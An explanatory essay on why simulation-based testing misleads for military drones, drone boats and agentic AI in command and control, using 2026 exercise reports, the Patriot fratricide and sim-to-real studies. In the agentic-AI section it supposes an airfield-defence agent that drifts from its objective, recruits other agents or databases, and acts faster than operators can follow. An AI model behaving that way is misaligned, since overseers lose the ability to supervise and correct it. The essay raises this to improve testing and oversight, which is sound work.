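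US soldiers had trouble with drones during an exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The Army had scheduled it for 20 to 29 July at Fort Irwin, California (*Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, U.S. Army, 2026). DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes the problems, based on a reporter's four days there. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone, said that it overheated if it stayed in the air too long, so he had to keep it moving. Anduril lists a range of more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. High ridges and competing radio signals cut other drones off from their operators.

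The Wall Street Journal reported on the same exercise in October. According to 凤凰网's Chinese retelling of that report, *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), servers also overheated, batteries ran flat and would not recharge, and soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. Bennett said a gust could push his drone into a hillside. The crew of a drone made by Theiss UAV Solutions waited a long time for its battery to charge and then needed another ten minutes to launch it.

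Anduril confirmed the overheating, said it had already tested the drone in hot and cold conditions, and promised changes to its software, procedures and cooling. Shawn Theiss, of the other maker, said his company's drone usually takes off within three minutes, but untrained soldiers or a faulty radio part from another supplier can cause delays. He added that the drones in the exercise were more than three years old, so their batteries may have degraded.

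Anduril's reply suggests that listing "heat" as a factor isn't enough. A drone can pass a test in a hot chamber and still overheat when it hovers in direct sunlight an hour after charging on a hot rock. Theiss's reply points to battery age, which testers can easily forget because a simulated battery performs like new in every run unless somebody programs it to age.

None of these accounts describes simulated tests of the drones, so the exercise doesn't show that a simulator had wrongly cleared them. It also provides little evidence about the AI, because soldiers flew the drones without full autonomy or AI assistance, according to 凤凰网, although DefenseScoop mentions software that let one operator fly three aircraft at once. The Army wanted to find such problems. Before the exercise, the Army said it would see how its new command system coped with desert heat, according to Breaking Defense's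 *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026).

It is also hard to tell which failures the equipment caused. The Army kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. Teledyne FLIR, another drone maker, complained of having very little time to train the operators and doubted one soldier's report of a 30-second delay. Some equipment did well, including a water-cooled drone called the Perimeter 8 that worked day and night.

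The problem also occurs outside deserts. Command Sergeant Major Shaun Curry of the 25th Infantry Division said that some drones the Army had tested elsewhere soon failed in Hawaii's hot, salty air, according to Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*. A short live trial in each kind of climate is a cheap way to find out what a simulator lacks. Engineers can then add the missing condition and study it in thousands of runs.

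### An opponent who adapts

A real enemy will repeat any tactic that beats the system, even if it was rare before. Suppose attackers can choose among ten tactics, and a counter-drone battery fails 90% of the time against the first and 1% of the time against each of the other nine. The battery will fail in 9.9% of simulated attacks if the simulated enemy chooses evenly among the tactics, but in 90% of real attacks if the real enemy uses only the first.

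In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA spent six days training an AI to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held branches in front of himself and pretended to be a tree. A simulator built from recordings of walking Marines would not have included these tricks.

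Fort Irwin has a full-time opposing force whose job is to beat visiting units. According to Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), brigades have struggled against its jamming and AI-generated disinformation, and one of the force's captains blamed "an over-reliance on technology". 凤凰网 reports that Ukrainian drone pilots beat an American armoured brigade in an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026.

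Operators adapt too. When jamming disturbed the picture from their drones in July, soldiers flew higher until it cleared. A scripted crew would have stayed at the same height, so a simulation can also make a human-machine team look weaker than it is. Testers can measure how both sides adapt by having the same red team attack the same crew ten times and recording the failure rate each time. A rate that climbs from 5% to 40% and then falls to 15% would suggest that the red team found a weakness and the crew then learned to counter it, which commanders couldn't see from the average.

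### A different war from the one in the test

Nobody knows how often each condition will occur in the next war. If the mix of conditions differs from the simulated one, both the failure rate and how much operators can trust an alarm will change.

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are the clearest military case. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. But during the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

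Suppose a system recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. A test with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights would produce, on average, 500 true alarms and 0.05 false ones, so operators would learn that an alarm means a missile. A war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights would produce nine true alarms and about four false ones. The system would mistake friendly flights for missiles at the same rate as in the test, but almost a third of its alarms would be false.

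Testers can't predict the ratio of friendly flights to missiles, but they can choose an unacceptable rate of false alarms and calculate the ratio that would produce it. In this example, more than one alarm in ten will be false once there are more than about 1,100 friendly flights per missile. Air commanders can judge whether a campaign might exceed that threshold, even if they can't say what the actual ratio will be.

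### Errors shared by the simulator and the design

If a system and its simulator are built on the same wrong assumption, testing one against the other will not reveal the error. The Hubble Space Telescope is a well-known case of a similar error in a test device. Technicians used the same optical instrument to guide the polishing of the telescope's main mirror and to check the result. One of the instrument's lenses was 1.3 millimetres out of position, so the mirror was polished to the wrong shape but still passed its main test. Two simpler instruments had shown the error before launch, but staff trusted the more precise one.

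Software has the same weakness when one company's program controls another company's machine. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and stopped in the water. Navy personnel took until nine the next morning to tow them to shore, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post relaying a Wall Street Journal report. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* puts the number of failed boats at more than a dozen.

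In a follow-up report, sailors wrote that company representatives had misguided the military, and warned of safety violations and possible deaths. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril has responded to such reports by saying it tests constantly and that frequent failures are part of how it develops weapons.

In a different Navy test that July, one drone boat stalled and another hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters revealed the collision, which involved boats built by Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and overturned the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software, according to the Reuters report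 carried in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering multiple obstacles*.

The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents. L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon paused its contract with L3Harris.

A simulator can easily hide this kind of communication failure. Suppose that, according to an interface document, a boat accepts a new speed command at any time, but the real engine controller rejects any command that arrives within half a second of the last one. One programmer uses the document to write the autonomy software, and another uses it to write the simulated boat. The two programs work together in all 10,000 runs because both contain the same mistake. The published accounts don't show whether anything like this happened to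 the Navy's boats, or whether the boats had passed tests in simulation.

The stalled boats also show a problem with testing one machine at a time. Stopping is a sensible response to a confusing command when a boat is alone, but in a group the stopped boat becomes an obstacle. Because all the boats run the same software, 30 can fail for the same reason on the same night, so testers shouldn't count 30 successful boats as 30 independent successes.

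The Navy kept using drone boats. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, the type of boat TRT World identifies in the collision video, took part in its first live-fire training exercise in 2026.

One remedy is to have a second team build another simulator without seeing the first, but this helps less than one might expect, because people find the same things difficult and the second team inherits any mistake in the specification. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the launch logic for an imaginary missile interceptor from the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Connecting the real engine controller to the simulator avoids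 the problem for that component, because the simulator no longer relies on anyone's description of it.

### A system that changes after the test

The Army's new command system combines more than 40 applications, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If each one received an update about once a month, the system would change more than nine times a week, and almost no test result would describe the current version for more than a few days. The Army's test command told DefenseScoop that suppliers fix software and add functions between exercises. These changes improve the system but make evidence from the previous exercise less current.

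Armed forces buy hardware over decades, while its software needs changes within days or hours. Sofia and colleagues call this general problem the "lifecycle paradox". Testers can rerun old scenarios after each update, but some AI systems also change in service without an update.

### AI agents in command and control

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can use tools such as databases and other software, and may remember earlier events. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised rigorous tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods could deliver such tests.

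A review of 240 documented testing practices, from tests of single components to monitoring after deployment, identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. It concludes that agents weaken all eight.

Suppose the army adds an agent that plans the defence of the battery's airfield. It chooses which weather and intelligence reports to read, keeps notes between attacks, and can pass jobs to other agents. The assumptions might fail like this:

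| What testers assume | What the airfield agent might do |
|---|---|
| The range of possible behaviour has known limits | Combine its tools in an order that nobody tried |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Pick its own reports to read |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | Start using a new database or bring in another agent |
| Behaviour is repeatable | Make a slightly different first step, which changes all the later ones |
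| Test results stay current | Plan with notes from 60 attacks that happened after the test |
| The objective stays the same | Begin to save interceptors at the expense of aircraft |
| Good components make a good whole | Agree on a plan that needs the same interceptors as another agent's plan |
| An operator can supervise the system | Act faster than the operator can follow |

Richard and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the inference from test results to a claim about the fielded system. The airfield agent might pass 300 simulated attacks, and those results might be recorded accurately. But if the agent has different notes and tools when the army uses it two months later, the 300 passes no longer support the claim that it will plan well. A programme can therefore meet every procedural requirement for testing without justifying the decision to field the system.

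They think that the documented methods can't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system behaves. Narrower claims may still be possible once suitable methods mature:

- *A bounded mission.* The agent assigns crews and interceptors at one airfield, using a fixed list of sources.
- *Correct steps as well as correct answers.* A run fails if the agent reaches a good plan by misreading a report.
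- *Limits that software enforces.* The launcher refuses any plan that assigns an interceptor to a flight on the friendly list.
- *Known variation between runs.* In 100 repeats of the same attack, 92 plans are nearly identical and 8 leave the runway undefended.

Managers have to handle the uncertainty that testing can't remove. Richard and colleagues recommend giving test evidence an expiry condition and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the airfield, the army could copy the agent every week, including its current notes, and run the copy through the same 300 hidden attacks. If the agent passed 288 at acceptance and the copy passes 270 now, the fall from 96% to 90% is too large to blame on chance, and the army should stop relying on the old result.

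The study reviews documents and doesn't measure any agent's failures, so it can't show how often a conventional test would give a wrong prediction. It also doesn't assess whether operators can supervise agents, because that requires experiments with people, which are outside its scope.

The assumptions about stability may be a more serious problem than those about limits and inputs. Testers who draw missions at random don't need to list an agent's possible behaviours, just as a pollster doesn't need to list every reason for voting. They do need future missions to resemble the sampled ones, and they need the agent to start each mission in the same state, which an agent with a growing memory doesn't do.

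An army could restore much of that stability by wiping the agent's memory before every mission and fixing its list of tools. This would make the agent less useful, since it couldn't recognise a trick from an earlier attack. Whether the loss is worth it depends on the job, and commanders could find out by testing both versions.

Copies of one AI agent can make exactly the same mistake at the same moment, which two human staff officers rarely do. Armies also know a good deal about how officers fail. They therefore have better grounds for relying on officers without testing every possible behaviour, even though officers also learn, change their minds and delegate.

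### When testers compared simulation with reality

The most direct evidence comes from running the same scenarios in a simulator and in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports doing this with a self-driving car. A program generated simulated scenarios in which a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The researchers then repeated some that had ended safely and some that hadn't on a test track, using a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

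Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The numbers of cases were small, and the percentages are consistent with 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. If those were the counts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and from 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones.

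The second figure sounds reassuring, but simulated passes usually outnumber simulated failures by a wide margin. Suppose the battery's simulator had the same accuracy, and 100 of 10,000 scenarios ended in failure. About 62 of those 100 would also fail in reality. Of the 9,900 that passed, one in 15 would fail, which makes 660. More than nine in ten of the real failures would therefore come from scenarios that the battery had passed. (The real share would probably differ, because Fremont and colleagues picked their cases and didn't sample them at random.)

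Someone may die if a system passes in simulation but fails in the field, whereas a failure that occurs only in simulation may lead engineers to waste a month repairing a fault that doesn't exist.

Simulators and driving software have changed a lot since 2020, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical self-driving car with a detailed simulated copy of it. The study still found important differences between the two, but it also identified kinds of test whose results carried over, so testers could skip the physical version. Knowing which tests carry over is more useful to an army than one overall percentage, because it shows where to use a limited number of live trials.

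Neither study included an enemy, a trained crew or a weapon. Nobody appears to have published the same two shares for a military AI system, though an army that had re-created its live trials in simulation could calculate them in an afternoon.

### Why more runs don't remove the doubt

Suppose the battery's testers think there is a 5% chance that their simulator omits a mechanism that causes failure in 1% of real runs. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the expected failure rate, or one failure in 2,000 runs.

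Further simulated runs can't reduce the 5%. A simulator without the mechanism produces the same clean results whether or not the mechanism exists in the real world, so clean results aren't evidence either way. They reduce only the expected failure rate from causes that the simulator includes. If the testers start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, that rate is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs:

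| Clean simulated runs | Expected failures from simulated causes | Total with the omitted mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0501% |

Going from 10,000 runs to a million takes 100 times as much computing and barely changes the total. After 10,000 runs, testers should spend their money on the simulator's weaknesses.

Live runs do change the 5%, because the mechanism can show itself in them. After n live runs without a failure from this cause, the chance that the mechanism exists is:

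0.05 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.95)

After 20 clean live runs, the chance that the system has the failure mechanism is still 4.1%. After 300, it is about 0.26%, but few armies could afford that many. Testing under a well-chosen condition takes far fewer runs. If the testers suspect heat, and the mechanism would cause half of all runs to fail on a very hot day, five clean runs on such a day reduce the chance to 0.16%. But the testers have to suspect heat first, and clean runs in hot weather do not rule out a problem with salt air.

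The average of 0.05% also doesn't show how the failures would be distributed. The mechanism either doesn't exist and causes no failures, or it exists in every battery the army owns. If it exists, a battery that fights 200 engagements has an 87% chance of at least one failure from it. The army can't spread this risk by buying more batteries of the same type.

The 5% is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to guessing zero. An army could instead base the estimate on its own record. If 3 of its last 40 accredited simulators lacked something that caused a failure in the field, 7.5% would be a reasonable starting estimate for the next simulator.

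### The case for simulating anyway

Defenders of simulation can reply that live trials have the same defects, since they are few and staged. At Fort Irwin, soldiers had to share the airspace, so they flew in short windows and over short distances, and they fired blanks. Five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior officers entered the area, according to 凤凰网. An army that relied on those ten days alone would learn a lot about operating in heat but almost nothing about a mass attack in winter. Some threats can't be staged at all, which is why the F-35 programme needed a simulator.

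Live trials can miss failures too, but that doesn't make simulated results more accurate. Twenty live shots and a million simulated ones can both miss the same failure. Still, the two methods usually have different gaps. Real heat affects a live trial even if nobody thought to test for it, while a simulator can stage attacks that no test range could allow.

Simulation can be useful without predicting a failure rate. In *Crashing Simulated Planes Is Cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) studied faults that programmers had fixed in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones. To their surprise, most of the faults occurred under simple conditions that ordinary simulation could reproduce. The study covered only faults that somebody had already noticed, and reproducing a known fault is easier than finding an unknown one. Still, it suggests that a modest simulator could have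 revealed the causes of many field failures if someone had run the right scenario.

Testers can use simulation to compare designs, but the comparison is unreliable when the simulator's errors favour one of them. Suppose drone A has a more powerful processor and finds 90% of targets in simulation, while drone B has a slower, water-cooled processor and finds 80%. In the desert, A has to land early to cool down and finds 60%, while B still finds 80%. Testers using a simulator that doesn't model temperature would choose the wrong drone, and additional runs would make them more confident in that choice.

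Testing both drones on one hot afternoon would reveal the mistake. Engineers could then measure how quickly each processor heats up while the drone hovers, add those measurements to the simulator, and run 10,000 missions at temperatures from 20 to 50 degrees to find out at what temperature the ranking changes.
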